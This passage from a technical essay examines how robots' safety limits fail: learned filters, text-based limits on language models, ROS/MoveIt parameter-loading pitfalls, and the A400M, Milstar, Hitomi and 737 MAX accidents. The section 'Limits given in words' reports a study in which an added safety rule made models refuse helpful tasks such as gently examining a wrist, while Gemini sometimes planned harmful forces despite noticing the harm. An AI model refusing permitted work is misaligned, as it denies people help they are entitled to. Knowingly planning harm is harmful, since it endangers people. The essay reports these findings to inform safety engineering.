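There is less evidence from real robots. Hu and colleagues show their tests on a Franka arm in a video, and Wilkinson and colleagues describe a run in which a Franka arm moved a banana twice while a person and a ball got in its way. Neither group gives rates. To let the arm touch the banana, Wilkinson and colleagues' software removes everything in a box around the banana from its map, which could presumably include the fingers of someone reaching for the banana. On a real G1, Morton and colleagues' torque filter alone let the hand go slightly past the limit during fast chops, because the model did not match the robot exactly. The two filters together enforced the limit better.

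Filters of this kind also look only one step ahead. When Morton and colleagues' simulated humanoid walked towards a bar at head height, bending forward would have avoided the bar, but the filter could equally make the robot lean back until it lost its balance. A person or another piece of software has to choose which way the robot bends.

Some researchers train the filter itself. *FAITH* (2026) trains one for a G1, and when the filter finds no safe command, it chooses the one with the least predicted harm. *FAITH* acknowledges that learning errors leave the controller without a formal guarantee, and it reports no violation statistics from its tests on the real robot. A trained filter may cope with situations for which nobody can write down h, but safety then depends on a learned component again, which a separate check was supposed to prevent.

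### Limits given in words

An instruction to the AI model is the easiest limit to add. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, measured how well one works. They gave three general-purpose models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT 4.1 Mini, a picture of a scene and asked them to plan the forces and torques for a robot. Half of the tasks were harmful, such as breaking a wrist or strangling a neck. The others were helpful but also needed force, such as setting a dislocated wrist or massaging a neck. In half of the queries, they added Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being, and told the model to plan no force if doing so might break that law.

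Across 1,800 queries, the added text reduced harmful plans from 53 to 19 per cent and helpful ones from 50 to 38 per cent. In a second test, with 360 queries about how hard to grip, harmful answers fell from 67 to 1.7 per cent, but helpful ones also fell, from 91 to 45 per cent. The models refused some gentle grips, such as feeling a swollen wrist for a fracture.

The effect depended heavily on the model. With the added text, Claude planned no harmful forces, but it also stopped answering the helpful grip requests. Gemini sometimes identified the harm and planned a force anyway. The text also didn't act as a cap on force, since the average size of Claude's planned forces in the helpful tasks roughly doubled, from 9.4 to 18.5 on the study's unitless scale.

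These were written plans from models that are now more than a year old, and no robot touched anybody. Newer models may be better at telling acceptable contact from harmful contact, but written instructions and force limits would still differ in kind. A written instruction can distinguish a massage from an assault, which a force limit can't do, but it may fail on the next query. A clip at 20 newtons works every time, but it would also allow 20 newtons on somebody's throat. A robot that touches people needs both, with the numerical limit applied to the model's output.

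### The dispute over adaptive limits

Amir Sharif, a founder of the robot-safety company 3Laws, thinks fixed limits are too crude. In *Rethinking robotic safety* (2026), he argues that today's standards assume robots in fenced cells and do not suit machines that learn new tasks and walk around. He proposes a "virtual, programmable cage", a boundary that software moves in real time as the robot and the people near it move. His company would benefit from such a change, but fixed limits do make robots needlessly slow, as when a robot in an empty room keeps to the trapped-hand limit of 0.15 metres per second, a small fraction of the speed it could reach.

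Others want safety logic to stay separate from AI. They can draw on ISO/IEC TR 5469, which explains why learned functions are hard to guarantee and mentions that some safety standards expressly forbid AI. But the report does not require separation. It covers both conventional safety functions that supervise AI-controlled equipment and AI inside the safety function itself. It is guidance, and it does not assign quantitative safety levels to AI, according to the certification company Nemko. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, also covers both uses, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. One part of it was still a committee draft when a round of comments closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*.

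The best argument against adaptive limits is that they depend on knowing the context. In the braking example, the permitted speed rises with the distance d. If a camera system misses the nearest person and reports 2.3 metres instead of 1.3, the filter permits 2.8 metres per second, and the robot needs 2 metres to stop from that speed. The error raises the limit when someone is in danger, whereas a fixed cap of 0.15 metres per second would stay the same.

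Sharif calls for a "deterministic safety kernel" so that the safety system behaves predictably even if the AI's perception "hallucinates". In doing so, he accepts much of the case for separating the safety system from the AI. Adaptive limits don't have to rely on AI. Speed and separation monitoring already slows a robot as people approach, using a fixed formula and sensors that engineers can assess to a stated reliability.

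He is less convincing when he recommends arrays of cheaper sensors over costly safety-rated parts. If three cameras each miss a person once in a thousand times and fail independently, all three miss the same person once in a billion times. If low sun blinds all three at once, the rate can be close to one in a thousand.

Those who favour separation can also offer a compromise, in which the AI may tighten a limit but only a safety-rated sensor may relax it. The ordinary limit then still protects a person the AI fails to notice. This seems the sounder design for robots near the public, though Sharif's side could fairly object that a home robot without such a sensor would have to move slowly even when nobody was there.

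## Parameters that are missing, misnamed or never read

A fixed cap of 0.15 metres per second protects people only if the software that applies it has read the number. In many robots the number starts in a text file, and several programs have to pass it on before it can limit a motor's speed. If one of them fails to pass it on, the robot may start without reporting an error and move faster than anyone intended.

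Much of this software is public, so its handling of a limit is open to inspection. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is an open-source framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. One node may read a camera while another plans the path of an arm. MoveIt is a widely used motion planner for ROS 2, the current generation. The company PickNik maintains it and also sells an extended version, MoveIt Pro. On a robot that uses MoveIt, a speed limit typically takes this route:

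1. An engineer writes it in a file, usually named joint_limits.yaml.
2. A launch script, which starts all the nodes, reads the file and hands its contents to the planner.
3. Part of the planner, the loader, looks up the limit by name and stores it in a model of the robot.
4. The planner uses the model to decide how fast each joint may move along a path.
5. A controller turns the timed path into commands for the motor drives.

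### Two spaces in a file

Suppose an arm's elbow can turn at 2.5 radians per second. This figure stands in the URDF, a file that describes the robot's links and joints. People work near this arm, so an engineer wants to hold the elbow to 0.5 and writes:

```
joint_limits:
  elbow:
    has_acceleration_limits: true
    max_acceleration: 1.0
    has_velocity_limits: true
    max_velocity: 0.5
```

In YAML, the format of this file, indentation determines what belongs to what. All four settings here belong to the elbow. Now suppose the last two lines slip two spaces to the left:

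```
joint_limits:
  elbow:
    has_acceleration_limits: true
    max_acceleration: 1.0
  has_velocity_limits: true
  max_velocity: 0.5
```

The file is still valid, and anyone skimming it will see the right number, but the speed limit no longer applies to the elbow. The loader, *robot_model_loader.cpp* by Sucan and Jones (2012), looks for the elbow's settings only under names that begin with "robot_description_planning.joint_limits.elbow". If it finds no speed setting there, it keeps the value from the URDF without printing anything. MoveIt is meant to work this way, because the limits file is optional and only overrides the URDF, according to MoveIt's *Trajectory Processing*.

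The planner will therefore let the elbow turn at 2.5 radians per second. If the hand is 0.6 metres from the elbow and the other joints are still, the hand can move at 1.5 metres per second instead of the intended 0.3. For the arm in the earlier examples, which has an effective mass of 12 kilograms, the ISO/TS 15066 formula then gives a force of about 720 newtons on a person's chest, compared with 144 newtons at the intended speed. The permitted impact force is 280 newtons.

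Misspelling "elbow" would have been a bigger mistake but a safer one, because MoveIt would have refused to produce a motion. The acceleration limit would have gone missing along with the speed limit, and the URDF could not have replaced it. PickNik's *moveit_params Values* explains that a URDF can hold speed limits but not acceleration limits. The part of MoveIt that times the path would have found no acceleration limit and printed an error.

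### Flags that switch a limit on or off

The loader reads the number in max_velocity only if the enable flag, has_velocity_limits, is true. If an engineer forgets the flag or writes "has_velocity_limit" without the final s, the loader ignores the limit even though the number is correct and in the right place.

The table shows how the source code handles several versions of the elbow's entry, assuming that the URDF gives a limit of 2.5 radians per second and no other file supplies limits.

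| Entry for the elbow | Message | Speed the planner allows |
|---|---|---|
| Flag true, number 0.5 | None | 0.5 |
| Both speed lines two spaces too far left | None | 2.5 |
| Number 0.5, flag missing or misspelled | None | 2.5 |
| Flag true, number missing or misspelled | Error during loading, which then continues | 2.5 |
| Flag false | Error during planning | No motion |
| Name of the joint misspelled | Error during planning | No motion |

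In all of these cases, the planner still limits the elbow's movement, but it uses the limit in the URDF instead of the engineer's lower one. The URDF limit is often the fastest the joint can go, which may be acceptable if the robot is behind a fence. An industrial arm with its own safety controller would also still apply any limits set in that controller.

Other versions of the software treat the same omission differently. An older planner gave a joint without a speed limit a built-in default instead of reporting an error. *iterative_time_parameterization.cpp File Reference* (Sucan, Chitta and Pooley, 2020), which reproduces the source published by ROS, lists this default as 1.0, which would be twice the speed intended for the elbow. A smoothing routine in a 2022 release of MoveIt also uses a default and prints a warning only once. In ROS 1, the previous generation, the code for reading joint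 limits reported a missing entry only as a debugging message, which ROS normally hides from users, but a routine for enforcing position limits raised an exception if the joint had no speed limit. An engineer who has seen a missing limit stop the program on one robot therefore can't assume the same will happen on another.

The same flag can have different effects in different products. MoveIt's open-source loader doesn't read has_position_limits and applies any minimum and maximum position it finds. MoveIt Pro ignores both numbers if the flag is false and uses the range in the URDF instead. Moving an unchanged file from the open-source version to MoveIt Pro could therefore remove a narrower range that had worked for years.

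Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm made by Hello Robot, has a parameter called base_max_velocity with a default value of 1. The name suggests a speed, but the parameter is an on/off switch, according to Hello Robot's *Robot Parameters*. When it is on, a monitoring program slows the base if the robot's centre of mass is high, to keep the robot stable. Entering 0 to keep the base still would turn off this protection, and the base would then travel at whatever speed it was told to. Entering 0.3 would not limit the speed to 0.3 metres per second, but it would probably leave the monitor on, because Python treats any number other than zero as true.

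Other flags on Stretch affect its stop button, the runstop. If a joint's enable_runstop setting is 0, the joint keeps moving towards its target after somebody presses the button. Hello Robot offers this option because a gripper may need to keep hold of an object, which is sensible. But the wheels and the lift have the same setting, and few users would want to disable the runstop for those. All of these settings are on by default, but the software that prevents the arm from hitting the robot's own body is off by default.

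Hello Robot's list also seems to contain a misnamed parameter. It gives the lift's default acceleration twice, once as 0.2 and once as 0.12 metres per second squared. The second entry directly follows the speed of the base, so it presumably belongs to the base. Somebody who copied both lines into a file would probably set the lift to 0.12 and leave the base unchanged. This would be harmless here because the lift would only accelerate more slowly, but if the two values were swapped, the same mistake would make it accelerate faster.

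### Between the launch script and the program

A node can have a parameter file of its own, in which the top line has to match the node's name. In this invented example, max_joint_speed is a setting of a node called arm_controller:

```
arm_controller:
  ros__parameters:
    max_joint_speed: 0.5
```

ROS 2 lets a launch script rename a node when it starts, as ROS 2's *Passing ROS arguments to nodes via the command-line* describes. On a robot with two arms, the script might start the same program twice, as left_arm_controller and right_arm_controller. The block above then applies to neither, and each controller uses whatever default its programmer chose. Replacing the node name in the block with a wildcard fixes this, because the wildcard matches every node. It has to replace the whole name, so "arm*" would match nothing.

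Users have reported ROS 2 nodes that ignored their parameter files without an error. In *Params appear broken in ROS2?*, actinium226 (2019) reported that a program refused to start if the line "ros__parameters" was missing, but that a file with correct syntax set none of its values on the node. In another forum question, *ROS2 Run __params not affecting node*, a developer's node ignored its file without an error even when the name at the top was invalid. Both questions concern early versions of ROS 2, and the command for loading a file has since changed, so they are good evidence that the problem occurred but weaker evidence about current versions.

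ROS 2 has a safeguard that should reduce such errors. A node normally has to declare the name and type of every parameter it will accept, which ROS 2's *Parameters* describes as a way to make misconfiguration less likely. The declaration catches a program that asks for an unknown parameter, and it prevents some type mistakes, such as a true/false value where a whole number belongs. It doesn't help much with a misspelled name in a file. If the engineer writes "max_joint_sped", no node has declared that name, so the value is ignored and the default for the real parameter applies. Programmers can also make a node accept every name in its file. The misspelled parameter then appears in the node's list with its value of 0.5, and an engineer checking in a hurry may take this as proof that the limit is in force.

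A launch script can also load several files, perhaps one with the maker's settings and one for the site. If two files set the same parameter for the same node, ROS 2 normally keeps the value loaded last. According to MoveIt's *Time Parameterization*, MoveIt's setup program copies the limits file's values exactly from the URDF, and users can then lower them as needed. If a script loads a fresh copy after the edited file, the elbow's limit returns to 2.5 radians per second, even though both files are correct.

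### Values that arrive too late or do not last

ROS 1 stored parameters on a central server, and a node could start before the launch script had put the node's values there. This could depend on how busy the computer was, so a robot might apply its limit correctly in ten tests and start without it on the eleventh.

ROS 2 attaches parameters to individual nodes, which removes that race, but timing still matters because an operator can change a parameter while a node is running. The change takes effect only if the node reads the value again or has a function that reacts to the change. MoveIt's loader reads the joint limits once, while it builds its model of the robot, and its source file contains no such function. Suppose the operator notices the fast elbow and sets the limit to 0.5 on the running robot. ROS 2 can accept and display the new value while the planner keeps using 2.5.

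When a node does react to a changed parameter, the change usually lasts only until the node stops, because a parameter exists only as long as its node does. If a museum slows its robot down for a school visit and someone restarts the robot over lunch, it will return to the speed in its parameter file unless its programmers have arranged for the change to be saved.

A software update can also stop a parameter from being read. Version 10 of MoveIt Pro removed a group of settings for carrying out planned movements, and PickNik's documentation says they are now "silently ignored". One of them, allowed_start_tolerance, limited how far the arm could be from the planned starting position. Old configuration files still load, so a customer who relied on that check has to read the documentation to learn that it is gone.

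### From the planner to the motor

Once the limit is in the planner's model, the planner multiplies it by a scaling factor between 0 and 1, which a user can choose for each movement. A factor of 0.5 halves the permitted speed of every joint. In MoveIt Pro, a factor of 0 means the factor is unset, so the robot moves under the full limit instead of stopping, according to PickNik's *Control End-Effector Speed*. Another setting in the same product, time_scale_percentage, does pause the robot at 0. The open-source version of MoveIt replaces a factor of 0 with a default, but it prints a warning first.

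The planner's limit also applies only to movements the planner produces. MoveIt Pro has a separate controller that follows streams of speed commands without planning. According to PickNik's documentation, the planner's joint limits do not apply to this controller. It has its own limits, under different names and in a different file, and other software can raise or lower them while the controller is idle.

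This matters for embodied AI because a learned controller often sends its targets this way, without going through a planner. An engineer could write joint_limits.yaml correctly and confirm in a test that planned movements obey it, yet the arm could exceed the limit as soon as the learned controller took over. The limit has to be set in both places, and whoever changes one has to update the other.

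The last chance to apply a limit in ordinary ROS software comes just before the command goes to the motor drive. The ROS 2 framework ros2_control handles this step. According to its changelog, it has included joint limit enforcement since version 4.28.0, released in April 2025. Before that, developers often had to add the check to their own controller or hardware driver. A limit at this point is valuable because it applies to both planned and streamed commands.

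It can still be off. The documentation of ros2_control describes three switches, which disable the limits for the whole robot, for one joint, or for one type of command to a joint. The switch for a joint is a single line in the robot description:

```
<limits enable="false"/>
```

When limits are active, the program prints them at startup, along with which kinds are missing. In the documentation's example, a joint has limits on position, speed and effort but none on acceleration. If someone has disabled the limits, the only sign may be that this message doesn't appear, which is easy to overlook among hundreds of other lines. In the documentation for one supported version of ROS 2, the section on how to configure the limits contains only "tba".

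Such switches are often useful in simulation, where a developer may want to see what an unrestricted controller does and a collision does no damage. The same file becomes dangerous when it is loaded onto the real machine. A simulator can also enforce a limit that the robot's own software does not. In *How are Joint Limits enforced?*, a question on a robotics training forum, a developer who had been working with a simulated robot was writing the software for a physical one. The course template for that software did not include the code that enforces joint limits. The template would still have run, but the developer noticed the omission by reading the source.

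### A study of 228 questions

*Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas et al., 2024) provides the best systematic evidence on these mistakes. The researchers collected all 67,189 questions posted between January 2011 and November 2022 on ROS Answers, the main ROS help forum at the time. They kept the 27,547 with an accepted answer, then narrowed these to the 13,740 that mentioned relevant terms such as "parameter" or "launch" and did not concern installation or build errors. One researcher drew questions at random from this set and picked out those that described a failed attempt to configure a robot. The team analysed these in batches and stopped after 228 questions, when a new batch no longer changed their classification.

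They sorted the mistakes into 12 categories with 50 sub-categories. Three of the sub-categories describe most of what can happen to the elbow's speed limit:

- A *missing* parameter is one that a program requires and cannot find. The program may crash, which is at least easy to notice.
- With a *default*, the program also fails to find the parameter but carries on with a built-in value that may not suit the robot.
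- In a *dead write*, somebody sets a value under a name that no program reads, often because of a typing error or because a developer has renamed the parameter.

A dead write often causes one of the other two problems. If an engineer misspells max_joint_speed, the misspelled line is a dead write and the correct name is missing, so the program crashes or uses a default. Canelas and colleagues note that such cases are hard to track down because ROS may not warn about the unused name or the missing one. In one of their examples, a developer left out a parameter called tf_prefix, which keeps the position data of different robots separate. The software used its default and put all the robots into a single tree of positions.

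The researchers then searched the literature from 2018 to 2022 for techniques that detect or prevent such mistakes. They found 18, which together addressed 23 of the 50 sub-categories, often only for one kind of robot. The other 27 had no technique, including every type of mistake in launch files and every type that involved timing. Missing parameters, defaults and dead writes each had at least one technique.

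The study is a good guide to what kinds of mistake exist, but it can't show how common they are. The 228 questions make up 0.3 per cent of the forum, but the team stopped once they had enough for their classification, so this figure doesn't measure the share of questions about misconfiguration. The forum is also a skewed sample, because people ask for help when they have noticed a problem. An arm that moves five times too fast but does its job may never lead to a question, so the silent failures that matter most for safety are probably underrepresented. The researchers also acknowledge that industrial companies may have problems they don't disclose.

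The sample also cannot show how often such mistakes hurt anyone. A forum question describes a developer's difficulty, usually at a desk or in a laboratory, and the study did not record injuries. Studies of bug reports come a little closer to measuring frequency. Canelas and colleagues cite one in which misconfigurations made up about 27 per cent of the bugs in software for self-driving vehicles, and another in which they made up about 20 per cent of the bugs in two open-source drone autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot. Both figures are shares of reported bugs. Estimating the risk to a person standing next to a robot would require the number of faults per hour of operation and how many of them made the robot exceed a limit.

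### The A400M crash near Seville

Missing parameters contributed to a fatal plane crash on 9 May 2015. A newly built Airbus A400M, a four-engine military transport aircraft, took off from Seville on a test flight before delivery. Within minutes, three of its engines stopped responding to the controls. The aircraft crashed, killing four of the six crew members.

A computer controls each engine and needs a set of numbers called torque calibration parameters. Torque sensors differ slightly from one engine to the next, so the computer has to convert the raw reading into the actual torque. In a simplified form, the conversion might be

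torque = gain × sensor reading + offset

where the gain and the offset are particular to that engine. If they are missing, the sensor may work perfectly, but the computer can't tell how hard the engine is turning its propeller.

Investigators suspected that somebody had accidentally wiped these parameters on three engines while installing the engine software at an Airbus plant, according to a Reuters report in Hürriyet Daily News, *A400M probe focuses on impact of accidental data wipe*. The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data* also explains that the parameters are unique to each engine and that the computers cannot work without them. Both reports date from early in the investigation. CITAAM, the Spanish military's accident commission, found in a preliminary analysis of the flight recorders that engines 1, 2 and 3 had stopped responding after lift-off when the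 crew tried to change their power, Airforce Technology reported.

Airbus's chief strategy officer, Marwan Lahoud, blamed the installation. He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the recorders had revealed no structural defects but that there was "a serious quality problem in the final assembly" (AVweb, *Airbus Says Software Caused A400M Crash*). The engine software had no known bugs, according to Fortune (2015), which also drew on Handelsblatt. A review of its code might therefore have found nothing wrong. Airbus separately cautioned that it was too early for conclusions and that the accident would prove to have a combination of causes.

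The warning came too late to stop the take-off. A safety document seen by Reuters indicated that pilots would first learn of the problem at a height of 400 feet (about 120 metres). *Missing calibration parameters on 3 engines, detected after getting airborne*, a thread on a pilots' forum, quotes the passage. Its first contributor could not understand why such a foreseeable failure had no earlier warning. On the ground, the crew could have shut down the engines and called a technician, but at 400 feet they needed power from engines they could no longer control.

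MoveIt's path-timing code handles a missing acceleration limit better in this respect, because it halts planning before the arm has moved. With a fixed arm, even halting mid-motion would usually do little harm. A humanoid in mid-step is more like the aircraft, because it falls if its software halts on finding that a knee's stiffness value is missing. Machines that can't always stop safely need to check, before they stand up or take off, that every required parameter is present.

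If one of a large aircraft's four engines breaks down, the other three can keep it flying. Each A400M engine also had its own computer and data, but these safeguards did not prevent the accident because the same installation work affected three of the engines. Robots have a similar weakness when one script loads the parameters for all their joints.

Computing's *Airbus knew of software problems that caused fatal A400M plane crash* reports, citing a leak from the investigation, that investigators believed Airbus and European safety specialists had known about the software weakness before the crash. If they had, the more important failure was that nobody used that knowledge to add a check before take-off.

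Ten days after the crash, Airbus asked A400M operators to run specific checks on the control units of every engine. DW reported that the company had found the potential flaw in its own checks, separately from the official investigation. European buyers were told not to use the computer system that had installed the software. According to a trade report copied into the forum thread *Reports of A400 Crash, Saville, Spain*, Germany, Malaysia, Turkey and the United Kingdom had paused their A400M flights, while France kept its six aircraft flying. Spain also withheld permission for Airbus to test newly built A400Ms from Seville.

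Airbus said in June 2015 that the aircraft in service had been checked and were "100 percent protected from this failure". An inspection could confirm that an engine's data were present that day, but a later installation could still wipe them again, so the ban on the installation system was probably the more important measure.

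## Wrong values that the machine accepts

An inspection can confirm that a parameter is present, as Airbus's checks on the A400M did, but the parameter may still have the wrong value. If an engineer enters a speed limit as 2.5 instead of 0.25, the software still applies it because its name, location and format are correct.

### Five kinds of mistake

Many programs use a range check, which rejects any value below a stored minimum or above a stored maximum. It catches some kinds of mistakes better than others.

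| Mistake | Example on a robot arm | Does a range check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced decimal point | A speed limit of 2.5 metres per second instead of 0.25 | Only if the range ends below 2.5 |
| Wrong sign | A damping value of −5 instead of 5 | Yes, if the range excludes negative numbers |
| Wrong unit | A force limit of 140 newtons in a field that expects pounds | Only if the range ends below 140 pounds |
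| Outdated value | A payload of 2 kilograms after somebody fits a heavier gripper | No, because 2 kilograms is a normal payload |
| Dangerous combination | A high speed limit together with weak braking | No, because the check looks at each value separately |

A damping term with the wrong sign can speed a joint up instead of slowing it down. In the formula for joint torque, this term is −k_d × joint speed, which opposes the motion when k_d is positive. If k_d is −5, a joint turning at 2 radians per second receives an extra 10 newton metres in the direction it is already turning.

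Unit errors are easier to catch when the two units differ greatly in size. If someone enters 30 degrees per second in a field for radians per second, the limit is 57 times too high, and most range checks would reject it. Newtons and pounds of force differ by a factor of only 4.45. The 140-newton clamping limit for the chest becomes 623 newtons if the software reads the number as pounds. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after a mix-up between the same two units in thruster data.

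A correctly entered value can become outdated. In the earlier chest-impact example, the stored payload was correct until the arm picked up a heavier part.

### A constant at a tenth of its value

On 30 April 1999, Titan IV rocket B-32 launched from Cape Canaveral carrying a Milstar military communications satellite. Its Centaur upper stage was supposed to carry the satellite to a height of 22,300 miles, but left it in a useless orbit between 549 and 3,347 miles up. The satellite cost about $800 million and the launcher $433 million, according to Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, which quotes and analyses the US Air Force accident board's report.

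The Centaur measured how fast it was rolling about its long axis. A digital filter removed the effect of fuel sloshing in the satellite from this roll rate before the flight control software used it. One of the filter's five constants should have been −1.992476, but an engineer at the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, entered it as −0.1992476 by typing an exponent of zero instead of one.

The constant was wrong by a factor of ten, but the filter reduced the roll rate almost to zero. A standard digital filter with five constants shows how this can happen:

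output = b₀ × input + b₁ × previous input + b₂ × input before that − a₁ × previous output − a₂ × output before that

If the input stays the same, the output settles at

output = input × (b₀ + b₁ + b₂) / (1 + a₁ + a₂)

Suppose −1.992476 was the constant a₁, which would fit what happened. As invented values for the others, let a₂ be 0.9989 and let the three b constants add up to 0.006424. The bottom of the fraction is then

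1 − 1.992476 + 0.9989 = 0.006424

and the output equals the input. With −0.1992476 in place of the correct constant, the bottom is about 1.8, and only 0.36 per cent of the roll rate gets through. The correct constants almost cancel each other out, so a tenfold error in one of them reduces the output 280 times. A range check on a₁ would have been little use, because any value between −2 and 2 can be right for a filter of this type.

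In flight, the control software received a roll rate of about zero while the Centaur rolled back and forth. The rolling made the vehicle's fuel slosh and soon disturbed its pitch and yaw. After the first of three engine burns, the small control thrusters used almost 85 per cent of their propellant to steady the vehicle. The rest ran out about twelve minutes after the second burn, and the Centaur tumbled throughout the third. Leveson points out that the software ran as designed throughout the flight.

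Lockheed Martin and its contractors had many opportunities to find the error before launch.

| Check | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|
| The engineer's supervisor | Did not check the values typed by hand |
| Visual comparison with the intended constants | The two printouts used different number formats, and the reviewer overlooked the exponent |
| Quality assurance | Checked only that the report had the right signatures |
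| Lockheed Martin's system test | Used a simulation file with the correct constants |
| Independent software test | Used default constants |
| Independent range check and data comparison | Compared the flight value with a table that contained the same error |
| Independent design review | Examined the design document, which had the correct value |
| Gyroscope check on launch day | Used default constants |

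Only one of these checks, the visual comparison, compared the flight value with the intended one. The reviewer did not know that a colleague had typed the values by hand. The colleague had to do so because the original electronic file, created more than a year earlier, was no longer in its folder, and he was merging over 700 constants from many sources. Lockheed Martin's laboratory and the independent testers could both have used the real flight values, and each found out after the accident that doing so would have revealed the error.

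A week before launch, staff at Cape Canaveral noticed the symptom, unexpectedly low roll rates, and a guidance engineer reported it by voicemail and email. Control engineers in Denver attributed the change to a new set of flight data. This was true but incomplete, and they did not ask to see the readings. Two more engineers noticed low roll rates shortly before launch. One ran the gyroscope check in the table, and the other had no reference value to compare the rates with.

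The filter was unnecessary. The satellite's maker had asked for it early in the programme and later withdrew the request, but Lockheed Martin kept it for consistency.

### A minus sign in the emergency mode

The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after its launch. In orbit it had extended a long boom with instruments at the end, which changed its centre of mass and its resistance to turning, so its operators had to replace the parameters that depended on these properties. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) by JAXA, the Japanese space agency, says that the agency and a support company decided on 25 February to update the thruster parameters as well, which their pre-launch plan had not included.

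These parameters determine how long each thruster fires to produce a given torque. One software tool calculated them and gave some a minus sign. A second tool, which prepared the file for the satellite, needed the same numbers without the minus signs. Both were development tools for experts, and neither had a manual. The operator had used both tools before, but never for this job, and entered the negative numbers unchanged.

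JAXA explains the effect with a simplified example. Thrusters 1 and 3 turn the satellite in the positive direction about one axis, and thrusters 2 and 4 turn it in the negative direction. Suppose the satellite is rotating in the positive direction and the control system commands 100 units of negative torque to stop it.

| Thruster | Firing time with correct signs | Calculated time with wrong signs | Time after the fuel-saving step |
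|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The fuel-saving step subtracts the shortest of the four firing times from all four, because firing every thruster equally wastes fuel without turning the satellite. With the correct signs, the shortest time is zero, so the subtraction has no effect. If the signs are wrong, the shortest time is −100, and subtracting it adds 100 to every time. Thrusters 1 and 3 then fire, and the satellite spins faster.

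No thruster can fire for a negative time, so a check before the fuel-saving step could have caught the error. The subtraction then turned the negative times into ordinary numbers. Requests for positive torque still worked, so testing only those would have missed the error.

The operators sent the parameters to Hitomi on 28 February. The parameters apparently did no harm for 27 days, because Hitomi normally turned by changing the speed of spinning wheels inside it. On 26 March, a separate fault left the control software with a wrong estimate of the satellite's rotation. The software used the wheels to correct a rotation that did not exist, which made the satellite turn at about 22 degrees an hour. When the wheels reached their limit, Hitomi switched to an emergency mode, in which thrusters were supposed to stop the rotation and point the solar panels at the Sun.

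JAXA calculated that the panels would break off at about 150 degrees per second, roughly 25,000 times faster than the original rotation. Contact with the satellite ended before the thrusters fired, so this last part of the account comes from simulations and telescope observations of the debris.

The support company had a simulator for testing new parameters. One operator asked another in passing to run it, but did not make clear that the thruster parameters needed verifying, and nobody verified them. JAXA then ordered the change without asking for the test result. After the accident, JAXA's engineers simulated the wrong parameters and saw the spin accelerate, so the omitted test would very probably have revealed the error. The project held more than 60 coordination meetings on operations before launch, but none covered this parameter change.

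A sensor that detects the Sun's direction could also have revealed the slow rotation hours before the thrusters fired. The designers had excluded it from the decision to enter emergency mode because its field of view was too narrow and they did not want false alarms to interrupt observations.

Hitomi's emergency mode was meant to be its safe state, but the wrong parameters made entering it far more dangerous than the slow rotation that came before. A humanoid that kneels in an emergency could have the same weakness if kneeling uses stiffness values that no other movement needs, because those values could be wrong for months before the robot had to kneel.

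### A limit that applies to each activation

The 737 MAX had a different problem, because Boeing had deliberately chosen the number in its software. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's page *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

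The aircraft had an automatic function called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and on the Lion Air flight that sensor gave a false reading, so MCAS activated repeatedly. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that Indonesia's investigators listed the reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors.

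Boeing originally limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. Late in development, it extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, as Bellamy (2019) reports from the Indonesian investigation. The 0.6-degree figure comes from a press article copied into a pilots' forum thread, *MAX’s Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*. The article quotes the investigators as finding that the stabiliser moved much further under the higher limit than the original safety assessment had specified.

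Both limits applied to each activation separately, so neither capped the total movement. In an invented example, the stabiliser can move 5 degrees before it reaches its end stop, and the pilots undo up to 1.5 degrees after each activation. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser gains a net 1 degree each time and reaches the stop on the fourth activation. With a limit of 0.6 degrees, the pilots' correction cancels every activation. The lower limit would therefore have given the pilots much more time, but if they had done nothing, the stabiliser would still have reached the stop on the ninth activation.

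Boeing's safety analysis missed this because the company classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Bellamy explains that this classification ended further analysis of how the function might fail. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing therefore did not test the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator or look at repeated false activations. In findings reproduced by AirInsight, the investigators state that repeated activations without enough correction would drive the stabiliser to its maximum deflection, and that Boeing should therefore have reconsidered the effects of a failure.

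In its analysis, Boeing also relied on the pilots to move the stabiliser back with electric switches or cut off its motor. Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, it assumed that they would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing had some basis for relying on pilots, because a different crew had used the cut-off switches on the same aircraft's previous flight and landed safely.

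A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after MCAS again acted on a false sensor reading. The revised version that US regulators approved in November 2020 compares two sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too far. Pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. These changes directly address MCAS's repeated activation, which a return to 0.6 degrees alone would not have done.

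### Safe ranges and dangerous combinations

A drone can lose control even when every parameter is within its permitted range. In *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2021) looked for such cases in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. They call a permitted range a "range specification bug" if it includes values that make the drone unstable in some combinations.

Two of the parameters they studied show how this can happen. A drone moves sideways by leaning, which directs part of its thrust sideways. To keep its height while leaning at an angle θ, it needs

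thrust = weight / cos θ

The parameter ANGLE_MAX limits the lean, and its permitted range ran from 10 to 80 degrees. Another parameter, PSC_VELXY_P, is a gain that converts an error in horizontal speed into an acceleration:

acceleration = gain × speed error

The parameter could be set from 0.1 to 6, with a default of 2. To reach a given acceleration, the drone must lean at an angle θ, where tan θ = acceleration / 9.81. Suppose the drone is flying 5 metres per second too slowly and its motors can lift twice its weight.

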